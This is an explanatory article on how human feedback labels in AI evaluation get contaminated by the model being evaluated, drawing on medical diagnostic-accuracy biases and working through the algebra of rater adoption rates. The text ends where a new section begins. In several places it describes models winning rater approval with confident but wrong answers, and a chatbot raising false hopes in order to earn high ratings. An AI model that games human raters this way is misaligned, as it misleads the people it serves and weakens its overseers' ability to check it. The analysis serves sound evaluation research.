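# When human feedback labels are contaminated by the model being evaluated

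## How diagnostic tests are evaluated and how human feedback labels are made

A human feedback label is a judgement that a person records about a piece of data or about the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model: that a comment is abusive, say, or that an answer is wrong, or that one reply is better than another. Developers train models on such labels and also measure models against them. Trouble starts when the people doing the labelling have already seen what the model under evaluation decided. If a moderator reads that the model marked a comment as abusive, and calls the comment abusive partly for that reason, the result is a contaminated label: it depends on the evaluated model's output in a way that the labelling task does not require. A score computed from such labels partly compares the model with itself. A moderator who never saw the model's verdict gives a blind label. (In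 AI, "contamination" more often means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because the doctor who decides whether a patient is ill has often seen the result of the test being evaluated. Their terms and calculations apply to AI with little change and are easier to learn from medical examples.

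### The diagnostic accuracy study

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a test distinguishes people who have a condition from people who do not. Each patient undergoes both the index test, which is the test being evaluated, and the reference standard, which is the procedure whose result is treated as the truth. The reference standard may be a biopsy, a scan, an autopsy, months of follow-up or the opinion of an expert panel. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

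The results go into a two-by-two table. Here is one with invented counts for 200 patients:

| | Reference standard: condition present | Reference standard: condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 64 | 12 |
| Index test negative | 16 | 108 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all people for whom the two procedures agree, here (64 + 108) / 200, or 86%. AI developers routinely report accuracy, but some medical methodologists dislike it. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) decline to use it because, if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate.

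The diagnostic odds ratio summarizes the whole table in one number. Among people with the condition, the odds of a positive test are 64 to 16, or 4. Among people without it, they are 12 to 108, or one ninth. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 36. A test that carries no information would have a ratio of 1. Researchers often compare diagnostic odds ratios from flawed and sound studies to estimate how much a design flaw inflates accuracy. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) points out the measure's drawbacks. The ratio hides the balance between the two kinds of error. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity also has a ratio of 36, though it misses half as many sick people as the test in the table and raises twice as many false alarms. The ratios also tend to be large, and a good test can have one of around 100, far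 above what epidemiologists would ordinarily call a strong association.

All of these measures depend on both the index test and the reference standard. They count every disagreement as the index test's error, so errors in the reference standard distort them. Kohn and colleagues explain that if those errors are unrelated to the index test's errors, sensitivity and specificity are both too low, because the reference standard's mistakes are counted against the index test. More often, the two procedures tend to fail on the same patients, and then the figures are usually too high.

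Their example is a study of 212 patients with fits of coughing, 27 of whom the investigators concluded had whooping cough. A genetic test found 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, found only 8, and the genetic test was positive in 5 of those 8. Measured against culture, its sensitivity looked like 62.5%. Two procedures can agree too well because the same cases are hard for both, even if nobody running one sees the other's results. This makes it harder to infer influence from a high rate of agreement.

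### When the test helps to decide the diagnosis

A more direct fault arises when the index test has a hand in the diagnosis it is checked against. Incorporation bias is the error that results when the index test's result is part of the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues give the case of troponin T, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. A study of patients with chest pain reported how accurately troponin T predicted major cardiac events. One of those events was a heart attack, and the investigators had defined a heart attack by a raised level of troponin T. To that extent the test was predicting itself. (In fairness to the investigators, they had set out mainly to evaluate a different blood marker, and the troponin figures were a by-product.)

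Review bias is the error that results when the person applying the reference standard knows the index test's result. It can occur even if no written definition mentions the test. The standard illustration comes from *Rapid Measurement of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide* (Maisel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2002), which reports a study of 1,586 people who arrived at emergency departments short of breath. The study examined whether a blood test for a hormone that the heart releases under strain could identify the patients with heart failure. Two cardiologists reviewed each patient's records and decided the diagnosis. They knew neither the blood test's result nor the emergency doctor's conclusion, so the evaluation of the blood test was well protected from review bias. However, they did have the radiologist's reading of the chest x-ray.

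As a side result, the investigators reported how well other findings matched the cardiologists' diagnosis. An enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor, with an accuracy of 81%, ahead of a history of heart failure at 75%. Kohn and colleagues take this to show only that heart size weighed heavily with the cardiologists. This also affects the comparison with the blood test, which was 83% accurate at its usual cutoff. The cardiologists had seen the x-ray but not the blood test result, so the blood test's real lead is probably wider than two percentage points.

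Suppose the diagnoses in the invented table above were all correct, but the doctor who made them now sees the index test's result first. In half of the cases where the two would have disagreed, the doctor adopts the test's result. Eight of the 16 patients whom the test missed now count as healthy, and 6 of the 12 false alarms count as ill. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, specificity from 90% to 95%, and the diagnostic odds ratio from 36 to about 169. The test has not improved. These figures rise because 14 patients now have wrong diagnoses that match its results.

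Methodologists disagree about whether review bias and incorporation bias are two biases or one. Kohn and colleagues treat review bias as a kind of incorporation bias, since in both cases the classification of patients depends partly on the index test. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2003), in *The development of QUADAS*, a 14-question checklist for judging the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies, give each bias its own question. They argue that knowing a result is different from building it into the reference standard. In a study of brain scans for multiple sclerosis, for example, a reference standard that consists of follow-up, a spinal fluid test and the scan itself incorporates the scan, while one that consists of follow-up alone does not, even if the doctors know what the scan showed. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, also treat the two as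 separate.

The separate names are useful because the two faults are detected in different ways. Anyone can find incorporation by reading how a study defined the disease, but it usually takes an experiment to tell whether knowing a result swayed a doctor. Some studies don't fit neatly under one name. Maisel and colleagues list a normal x-ray, with no enlargement of the heart, among the findings that could confirm that a patient did not have heart failure. So the cardiologists had the x-ray in front of them, and for some patients it was also part of the stated grounds for the diagnosis.

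How much an index test can influence the reference standard depends largely on how much judgement the reference standard requires. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, note that independence is rarely a problem when both procedures are laboratory tests, or when the outcome is death. Independence is lost once a physician interprets the evidence knowing the index test result. Pavlou and colleagues describe an influence subtler than deference to that result, in which a positive index test prompts the reader of the reference scan to search it harder for signs of disease.

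Readers can still learn something from a study with this fault, because the direction of the error is usually known. Worster and Carpenter discuss a study of how well x-rays and CT scans detected blocked or broken shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain, in children. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had certainly looked at the scans. The scans still performed rather badly. The bias could only have made them look more accurate than they were, so that finding stands. A reader could have concluded very little from an excellent result, because the bias might have produced it.

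Checklists now routinely cover these issues. The STARD checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues requires investigators to state whether the people assessing the reference standard had access to the index test's results. The newest version of QUADAS, which the University of Bristol dates to February 2026, has reviewers describe the ideal trial for their question before they judge any real study.

### How people make labels for AI

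In AI, the human label usually serves as the reference standard, and the model's output is the index test. The simplest kind of label is the class label, where a rater assigns an item to a category, such as marking a message as spam or not spam. The message exists whether or not a model has processed it, so the rater can label it without seeing any model's output.

Unlike a class label, a correctness grade can be given only after a model has answered, because the rater marks the model's answer right or wrong or awards it points. A pairwise preference also requires model output, since the rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. A written reference answer, like a class label, can be made without any model output. A person solves the problem or summarises the document, and evaluators later compare models' answers with what that person wrote.

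Labelling of model outputs has become more detailed over time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that raters in early work often only chose the best of several outputs. Later projects had them rank the outputs, or both choose between pairs and score how far an output broke a written rule. The survey also describes a step in the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which classifiers built from GPT-4 checked outputs against rules written by people. Because a model made these judgements, not all feedback consists of human labels.

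These labels are used to produce three kinds of number or model. The most familiar is the benchmark score. If the 200 cases in the table were online comments, with columns showing whether human raters found them abusive and rows showing a model's classification, the model's score would be 86%. This is its apparent accuracy, the share of items on which it agrees with the human labels. The share it actually gets right may be higher or lower, depending on how good the labels are and how the raters arrived at them.

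Many tasks have no short answer to match against a key, and human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another model as an automated judge. Before relying on the judge, they need to validate it by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often the judge agrees. The judge's verdict is then the index test, and the human grade is the reference standard. Such checks are needed because automatic scores can be misleading. In the acknowledgements to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that automatic metrics for TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, were overstating the gains of models that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning.

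Labels matter most in that training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people record which reply they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, the reward. In the usual formulation, if d is the reward of reply A minus the reward of reply B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

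After that, the raters are mostly no longer involved. The original model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model towards replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. The reward model learns about quality only from the raters' choices. If something other than quality influenced those choices, the reward model will tend to learn that too, and training will then push the original model to produce more of it.

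Developers commonly hold back some of the preference pairs to test the reward model, counting how often it ranks the two replies in the same order as the raters did. In this evaluation, the reward model is the index test and the raters' choices are the reference standard.

Raters have to see a model's output to grade its correctness or state a preference, so asking only whether they saw one is not enough. Similarly, a cardiologist has to look at some evidence to judge heart failure, and the x-ray became a problem only when the investigators also reported its accuracy. In both kinds of study, readers need to know whether the label depended on the thing it is meant to check.

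## Which human feedback data have this fault and which do not

A pathologist has to look at the tissue specimen to diagnose cancer from a biopsy, so doing so isn't considered a bias. An index test is a reading of the specimen, for instance by a computer program that marks the slide as malignant. A pathologist who sees that mark before examining the slide is no longer an independent check on the program.

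The same distinction answers most questions about which human feedback has this fault. Raters have to read the answer they are grading, so reading it is not a fault. The fault begins when the model's output also indicates what the verdict should be. This may happen openly, as when the form is already filled in with the model's label, or within the answer itself, as when it opens with an assurance that every step has been checked. The medical comparison is weaker here because a tissue specimen contains no claims about how it should be judged. It is also weaker because a patient either has heart failure or does not before any cardiologist opens the file, while a rater may have no opinion about two replies until reading them.

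Searches of preprint servers, medical databases and the web found no work applying incorporation bias to RLHF or to human feedback in general, so the case-by-case mapping below is new analysis that other researchers have not tested. Several works draw part of the comparison. The closest, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), studies whether a cautious prompt makes medical chatbots less overconfident. A language model scored the answers, and Afrasyab calls this automated judge the index test and a panel of blinded clinicians the reference standard. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, adapts the QUADAS-2 checklist to studies of language models. One of its criteria is whether the model was blind to the reference standard, whereas in contamination the model influences the reference standard.

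Other researchers have applied statistics from diagnostic testing to automated judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating judges with a measure based on Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, then uses them to correct the judge's scores. The people labelling the sample must not have seen the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, both estimates will tend to be too high and the correction will remove too little error.

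The mapping needs three more terms from Kohn and colleagues. Partial verification bias occurs when patients with a positive index test are more likely to get the reference standard and the study leaves out everyone who doesn't get it. Differential verification bias occurs when the index test's result affects which of two reference standards a patient gets, and the two can disagree. Spectrum bias occurs when a study's patients are an unrepresentative mix, such as only the very ill and the very healthy.

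| Data | Specimen | Index test | Reference standard | Closest medical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label pre-filled by the model | The comment, sentence or image | The model's label | The label after the rater's corrections | Incorporation bias or review bias |
| Reference answer written after reading the model's answer | The question or source document | The model's answer | The person's answer | Review bias; incorporation bias if the person edits the model's text |
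| Correctness grade from a rater with no answer of their own | The model's answer | The implied claim that the answer is right | The grade | Review bias, often with differential verification bias |
| Pairwise preference | The two replies | The case each reply makes for itself | The rater's choice | Depends on the target: review bias or none |
| Automated judge's score, shown to the person validating the judge | The answer under assessment | The judge's score | The person's score | Review bias; incorporation bias if an unchanged score counts as the person's |
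| Test item chosen because the model failed it | The item | The model's answer | The answer key | Partial verification bias or spectrum bias |

### Labels, reference answers and grades

Pre-filled labels are the clearest case. The rater could classify the comment without the model, so any influence the model's label has is contamination. If the rater simply leaves the label in place, the dataset records the model's output as a human label, which is incorporation bias. If the rater considers the comment while seeing the model's label, the result is review bias. A finished dataset rarely shows which of the two happened. Researchers who study grammar by computer met this problem early because they commonly made their "gold standard" annotations by correcting the output of a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that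 this practice substantially inflated estimates of parser performance.

A label supplied by a model is contaminated only for evaluating that model or others that make the same mistakes. If developers use it to evaluate an unrelated model, its errors mostly lower that model's score, as they would with any imperfect reference standard. The same dataset can therefore be useless for scoring one model but tolerable for scoring another.

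The influence is harder to see in a reference answer that someone wrote after reading the model's answer. A person who summarises a long report with the model's summary on the screen sees no verdict, but does see which facts the model included and in what order. The two summaries may then both leave out the same important point, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies of automated judges, ranks having experts create a reference standard as the strongest way to validate a judge, because the standard provides an independent anchor. It is independent only if the experts create it before they see the outputs under evaluation.

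Correctness grades are less clear-cut. A grader with an answer key only has to compare the answer with it, but a grader without one must work out the right answer, and the handiest material for that is the model's own explanation. The answer is then both the specimen and the index test, and the test is in effect always positive, since a model that gives an answer normally implies that it is right. A grader who accepts a wrong answer because the reasoning sounds good repeats the claim they were supposed to check. This is close to review bias, except that the grader doesn't need to see a separate label or score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests this could happen because people take confident statements as more likely to be true, or because they assume complex language comes from a knowledgeable author.

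Checking some answers more carefully than others makes the problem worse. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that tested whether being unable to straighten the elbow is a good sign of a fracture. All 647 patients who could not straighten it had an x-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had one, and the investigators followed up the rest for later trouble. Kohn and colleagues estimate that follow-up missed about six fractures, which made the elbow test look better than it was. A grader who looks up the claims that sound doubtful but accepts the fluent ones makes a similar mistake. A model could then raise its score by making its claims sound less doubtful, without getting more of them right.

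### Whether a preference can be contaminated

Testing a reward model on held-back preference pairs is a fairly safe use of preference data, because the raters chose without seeing the model's ranking. The labels may still make the model look more accurate than it is. If it learned from raters who favor long replies too much, it will also favor them and agree with the raters' mistakes. These shared errors can arise without contamination, as they did in the whooping cough tests, which failed on the same patients although neither test influenced the other.

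People disagree about whether a model can contaminate raters' labels through the replies they are rating. Suppose a developer reports that raters preferred its model's replies to a rival's 60% of the time. The raters had to read the replies, which may have persuaded them to prefer that model's.

Labels do not have this fault if they are meant to record what the rater likes on reading a reply. That liking forms as the rater reads, so there is no earlier correct answer for the reply to distort, and a reply that wins by charm has won fairly. Some evidence suggests that people lack a settled standard beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade model outputs with a tool that helps people build automated checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading,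 and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fix the criteria completely before seeing outputs. Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar worry. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites Ian Soboroff's view that a document's relevance depends on the searcher's whole state of mind, which changes during the search.

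If the target is instead the judgement that the rater would reach after checking, a rating given before checking can be wrong. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training chatbots with delayed feedback, uses the example of a customer who asks a chatbot what to buy. The customer may be satisfied with the conversation and later find that the product lacks a feature they needed. Training on immediate satisfaction gives the chatbot an incentive to raise false hopes, so *RLHS* simulates what happens after the purchase and only then asks for a rating. The customer's first rating is contaminated if it differs from the later one because the chatbot's description was misleading.

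A study can fix in advance how much checking is enough, for example by requiring raters to check every factual claim against a source before choosing. It does not need their final and perfect judgement. Medical investigators do the same when they declare that six months of follow-up will settle a diagnosis. A rater might still reach different verdicts after ten minutes with a search engine and after a month of using the product. A defender of the first view could fairly say that the later verdict is just another reaction, formed in other circumstances, but this is less damaging when the study does not depend on a final verdict.

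Criteria drift does not settle the matter either, because the practitioners may have been discovering what they wanted all along, or the outputs may have been steering them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that experts wrote before and after seeing outputs. The experts first concentrated on knowledge in their field, and were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing the outputs. The paper leaves open whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs. The new criteria may have been sensible, since formatting matters to readers, but a model with polished formatting and weak knowledge would do better under the later criteria than under the earlier ones.

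Whichever target a study chooses, some raters may have no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place responses on a spectrum. It runs from non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because somebody asked, through preferences constructed on the spot from whatever is salient, to genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply reflect genuine preferences, and worry more about judgements on matters such as harm and political neutrality. When they excluded the least consistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistent raters evidently do more than add noise that averages out. But this result gives no reason to think the model's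 output caused their inconsistency.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI replies, chose the better one and then explained their choice. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed in only 9% of these 200 trials, and many wrote a justification for the wrong reply. They may still have had preferences, because the page did not show the two replies side by side, and some justifications drew on the reply originally picked, so they had retained something. The experiment tested whether people recognise an earlier choice, not whether the replies had swayed that choice. Still, it suggests that many such preferences are weak, and a weak preference would probably change easily if the screen showed a verdict.

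When a dataset mixes the two targets, the reward model learns from an average that may match neither. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the usual method assumes a single stable probability that one reply will beat another. They study what happens if that probability instead depends on the rater's state, such as attention or emotional strain. If d(s) is reply A's lead in reward over reply B for a rater in state s, the reward model learns from the average of 1 / (1 + e^(−d(s))) over all the states in the data. The same formula works if s stands for whether the rater has checked the replies. Suppose reply A is persuasive but wrong. Raters who have only read the replies put A ahead by one point, and 73% of them choose it. Raters who have checked put B ahead by one point, and only 27% choose A. If half the labels come from each group,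 A wins 50% of the time, and the reward model gives the two replies equal rewards, although neither group thinks they are equally good.

Researchers therefore have to specify which judgement they want. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the 73% in this example is a correct measurement or a badly contaminated one. A single questionnaire may ask for several kinds of judgement. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinicians compare pairs of answers on five dimensions. One was which answer is easier to verify, which an expert can reasonably judge from the answers themselves. Another was which is more factually accurate, which depends on facts outside both answers. The study hid the names of the AI systems and randomised their order. It also treated comparisons that included citations as secondary, partly because the citations might reveal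 the system or influence the raters' judgement of quality. Citations are a legitimate part of an answer when raters judge how easily a doctor can verify it. When raters judge accuracy, citations help those who open them and may mislead those who only notice that they are there.

Similarly, Kohn and colleagues say that a study that uses the treating doctor's diagnosis as the truth measures how well the test predicts that diagnosis, not how well it detects the disease. A preference that a rater gives after reading a response likewise measures how well the model wins approval. Approval may be what a developer wants to measure for a poem or a tone of voice, but it is a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct.

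Even when liking is the declared target, influences from outside the replies, such as the order of presentation or a model's reputation, are still faults. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A developer who tells raters that the new model is better and then asks which they like has influenced the result, whether or not liking is the target.

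### Automated judges and the people who check them

The medical comparison fits best when people validate an automated judge, because they have to read the answer but don't need to see the judge's score.

Many evaluation tools show human reviewers the score given by a language model judge. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, computer scientist Laura Dietz describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge scores an output and a person reviews the score, correcting it if they disagree. Dietz argues that most people will anchor on the score, meaning they start from it and adjust too little, and that under time pressure they will simply approve it. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it even when it was wrong. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways evaluation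 by language models goes wrong, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call this the Rubber-Stamp Effect.

The problem gets worse when developers give the reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples to imitate. If agreement then rises from round to round, the judge may have learned from the reviewers, or the reviewers may have stopped objecting, and the agreement figure would be the same either way. Whenever the tool records an unchanged score as the reviewer's own, the data have incorporation bias as well as review bias.

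Blind validation is feasible. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models reason about cultural norms, three annotators each labelled 35 responses without seeing the labels from two automated judges or knowing which model had written each response. They agreed with the judges on 85.7% and 86.7% of annotations. The annotators found that 59% of responses fitted the relevant norm, against about 49% for each judge, so the judges were too strict by human standards. If the annotators had seen the judges' labels, they might well have agreed with them more often, which would have made the strictness harder to spot.

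The discrepancy was bigger in Afrasyab, where clinicians rated answers without knowing the model, the prompt or either of two judges' labels. The main judge had flagged every answer that most clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. Afrasyab therefore treats the judge as a screening tool whose raw rates should not be taken at face value.

A description of blinding should specify what was hidden from the rater. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician and an automated judge agreed on 96.5% of 200 cases. The physician did not know whether a person or an AI agent had made each diagnosis, which guards against favouring one or the other. But an agreement figure is protected from review bias only if the physician cannot see the judge's verdict.

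Dietz acknowledges that blind graders get no help when they must give one number to a long answer under a complicated rubric, and that two graders may read the rubric differently. Dietz argues elsewhere that even a good validation certifies a judge only for systems like those already tested. If developers build the judge into their own system, so that the system selects whatever the judge rates highly, the old validation no longer applies to that system. The closest medical term for this is spectrum bias, because the cases that matter now differ from those in the study.

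Information can also leak in the opposite direction, from the reference standard to the judge. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compared AI models' descriptions of short clips with scores from an earlier study of people. Automated judges scored the models, and an audit found that the judges' prompt included an expected score based on the human average for each type of clip. The paper acknowledges that this made the comparison partly circular. As in the study of brain shunts, however, the leak cannot explain the result, because the models still scored below the human average and the leak would have pushed their scores towards it.

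### Test items chosen because the model failed them

Developers often build a hard test by keeping only the questions that an existing model got wrong. This selection biases the test even if the answer key is correct and the labellers never saw a model's output, so the fault is not label contamination. For example, two equally good models might each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with unrelated errors. If the developers keep the 200 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on the new test and the second about 80%. The procedure lowers the score of the model used to select the questions, whereas pre-filled labels favour the model that supplied them.

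The medical counterpart is a study in which the test being evaluated affects who is included. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children had had their appendix removed, and surgeons rarely operated on a child without that pain. So the pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes it look useless for diagnosis.

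Selection can also distort the validation of an automated judge. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested judges that decide whether sources support the claims in AI-written search answers. One annotator labelled 101 claims, balanced between those that one of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had called supported and those it had called unsupported. The annotator and Gemini agreed on 95% of them. Kohn and colleagues explain that sampling by test result, as was done here, reveals only predictive values (the shares of positive and of negative results that are correct), not sensitivity or specificity.

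A judge's sensitivity can be much higher in a balanced sample than in ordinary use. Suppose that 95% of the claims it flags are unsupported and 95% of the claims it passes are supported. In a balanced sample of 100 flagged and 100 passed claims, it catches 95 of the 100 unsupported ones, so its sensitivity is 95%. If it flags only 100 of every 1,000 claims in ordinary use, it catches 95 unsupported claims and misses 45 among the 900 it passes, so its sensitivity is 95 out of 140, or 68%.

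Afrasyab used the judge's own labels to choose the first two sets of answers for the clinicians. The clinicians considered so few of these answers unsafe that the judge's sensitivity could not be estimated. Afrasyab then assembled a third set of 72 answers, chosen by type of question and prompt without regard to any judge's label. Selection based on a model's output does more harm when it also determines which labels are re-checked, as when developers re-check an answer key only where a model disagrees with it.

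## How far adopted verdicts move a score: the algebra

Suppose that a rater who can see the model's label copies it with probability λ, the adoption rate, and otherwise judges the item as if the label were not there. This simplifies how real raters behave, but it lets us calculate how far contamination moves a score. Voting theorists have modeled juries and committees in the same way. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983), gave each voter a fixed probability of voting with an "opinion leader". Here the opinion leader is the model under evaluation.

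### One adoption rate for every item

Let A0 be the share of items on which blind raters agree with the model, and A1 the share on which raters agree with it after seeing its label. A copied label always agrees with the model, and an independent one agrees at the blind rate, so

A1 = λ + (1 − λ)A0

and therefore

λ = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

The denominator is the share of items on which blind raters and the model disagree, so λ is the proportion of those disagreements that disappear once raters see the model's label. The doctor in the invented medical table had an adoption rate of 0.5, because agreement rose from 86% to 93%, half the way to 100%. Neither formula depends on the true labels, so both also apply to preferences. Both require A0, however, which can't be calculated from a dataset in which raters always saw the model's label. Experiments can measure agreement both with and without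 the model's label shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators showed a strong tendency to adopt a language model's suggestions.

Suppose half of a large set of comments are abusive. A model classifies 70% of the comments correctly, and raters who don't see its verdicts classify 80% correctly. Each is equally accurate on abusive and harmless comments. Assume also that, among comments with the same true label, the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors (conditional independence). Because there are only two labels, a rater and the model agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of comments) and when both are wrong (0.3 × 0.2, or 6%). Blind agreement is therefore 62%, eight points below the model's true accuracy.

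At an adoption rate of 0.3, apparent accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.62, or 73.4%, which is more than the model deserves. Meanwhile the labels have got worse. In three cases out of ten, people who are right 80% of the time now copy a model that is right 70% of the time, so label accuracy falls to 77%. For 1,000 comments, the counts are:

| | Blind labels | Labels at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label right | 560 | 602 |
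| Model right, label wrong | 140 | 98 |
| Model wrong, label right | 240 | 168 |
| Model wrong, label wrong | 60 | 132 |
| Apparent accuracy | 62% | 73.4% |
| Label accuracy | 80% | 77% |

The model loses credit when it is right and the label is wrong, and gains undeserved credit when both are wrong. The error in the score is the number of cases of undeserved credit minus the number of cases of lost credit. This is 60 − 140 with blind labels, which makes the score eight points too low, and 132 − 98 with contaminated labels, which makes it 3.4 points too high.

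The two biases cancel at an intermediate adoption rate. The model has to regain 8 of the 38 points on which blind raters disagree with it, so that rate is 8/38, or about 0.21. The score is then exactly right, although the labels are contaminated and only 78% accurate. If a developer switched to blind labelling at that point, the score would drop from 70% to 62%, and the developer could fairly object that the old figure was closer to the truth. But the old figure was right only by luck, because the adoption rate at which the biases cancel depends on the accuracy of the model and of the raters. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that rate is about 0.62.

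### Better labels and a weaker check

Contamination can also make labels more accurate, as it does with that stronger model. Blind raters agree with the model on 74% of comments. At an adoption rate of λ = 0.3, its apparent accuracy rises to 81.8%, which is still below its true accuracy of 90% but closer than the blind score. Label accuracy rises from 80% to 83% because the model is more accurate than the raters who adopt its verdicts. In general, label accuracy changes by λ × (model accuracy − rater accuracy).

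Contaminated data is better for anyone who only wants good labels or one rough score, but the developer loses an independent check on the model. The stronger model gets 100 comments in every 1,000 wrong. Blind raters make the same mistake on 20 of those 100, so their labels expose the other 80. Contaminated raters repeat the mistake on 44 and expose only 56, even though the total number of wrong labels falls from 200 to 170. The improvement comes entirely from comments that the model already classifies correctly, where there are no model errors to find. Developers will meet this case more often as models overtake the people who label for them, and those who audit only the overall quality of the labels will conclude that showing raters the model's output was a good idea.

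### Comparing two models

Ordinary label errors do less harm to a comparison than one might expect. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the time and memory that programs need, points out that when a label belongs to the item, an error in it affects every model. In its simulations, treating the errors as if each model had its own set inflated the standard deviation of the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. In the example here, two models that are each right 70% of the time both score 62% against blind labels, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. The label errors shrink a 20-point lead to 12 points, but the better model still scores higher.

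Contaminated labels favour the model whose labels the raters saw. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, the raters saw only the first model's labels, and the second model's errors are unrelated to the first model's and to the blind raters'. The raters' labels are 77% accurate, so the second model scores 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.23, or 60.8%. The first model scores 73.4%, so the own-model advantage is 12.6 points. The second model would have to be right 93% of the time to match the first model's score.

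In simulations of medical tests, Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found that an imperfect reference standard generally caused only limited bias in the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference standard's and the other test's errors were not, which is what happens with contaminated labels. Odds ratios were noticeably biased even when the errors were uncorrelated, which is a reason to compare models by differences in accuracy instead.

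The own-model advantage shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes, because when a rater copies the seen model's label, the unseen model also gets credit if it gave that label. For two models that would score the same against blind labels, the advantage is λ(1 − a), where a is the share of items on which the models agree. Two independent 70% models agree on 58% of comments, and 0.3 × 0.42 gives the 12.6 points. If the unseen model is also wrong on two thirds of the comments that the seen model gets wrong, the two agree on 80% and the advantage falls to 6 points. It falls to zero if they are always wrong on the same comments.

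Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, and did so more often if they were related or more accurate. Two related Llama models matched on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched on more than 99%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

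These percentages can't replace a in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. If two models are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on just 9% of questions, so a is only 58% even if they always give the same wrong answer. The advantage shrinks substantially only when the models also fail on the same questions. That is more likely for two versions of one model than for models with little in common, so a ranking based on contaminated labels will tend to favor models that resemble the one the raters saw.

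Adoption can also hide progress. Suppose a developer fixes 100 of the 300 errors that the 70% model makes on 1,000 comments and breaks nothing, a true gain of ten points. The new version's score rises by six points against blind labels, because it gains credit on 80 of those comments and loses it on 20. The score rises by only 1.2 points against labels from people who saw the old version's verdicts, at an adoption rate of 0.3, because the new version gains credit on 56 comments and loses it on 44. A developer could easily dismiss that gain as noise.

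### Adoption on the model's errors

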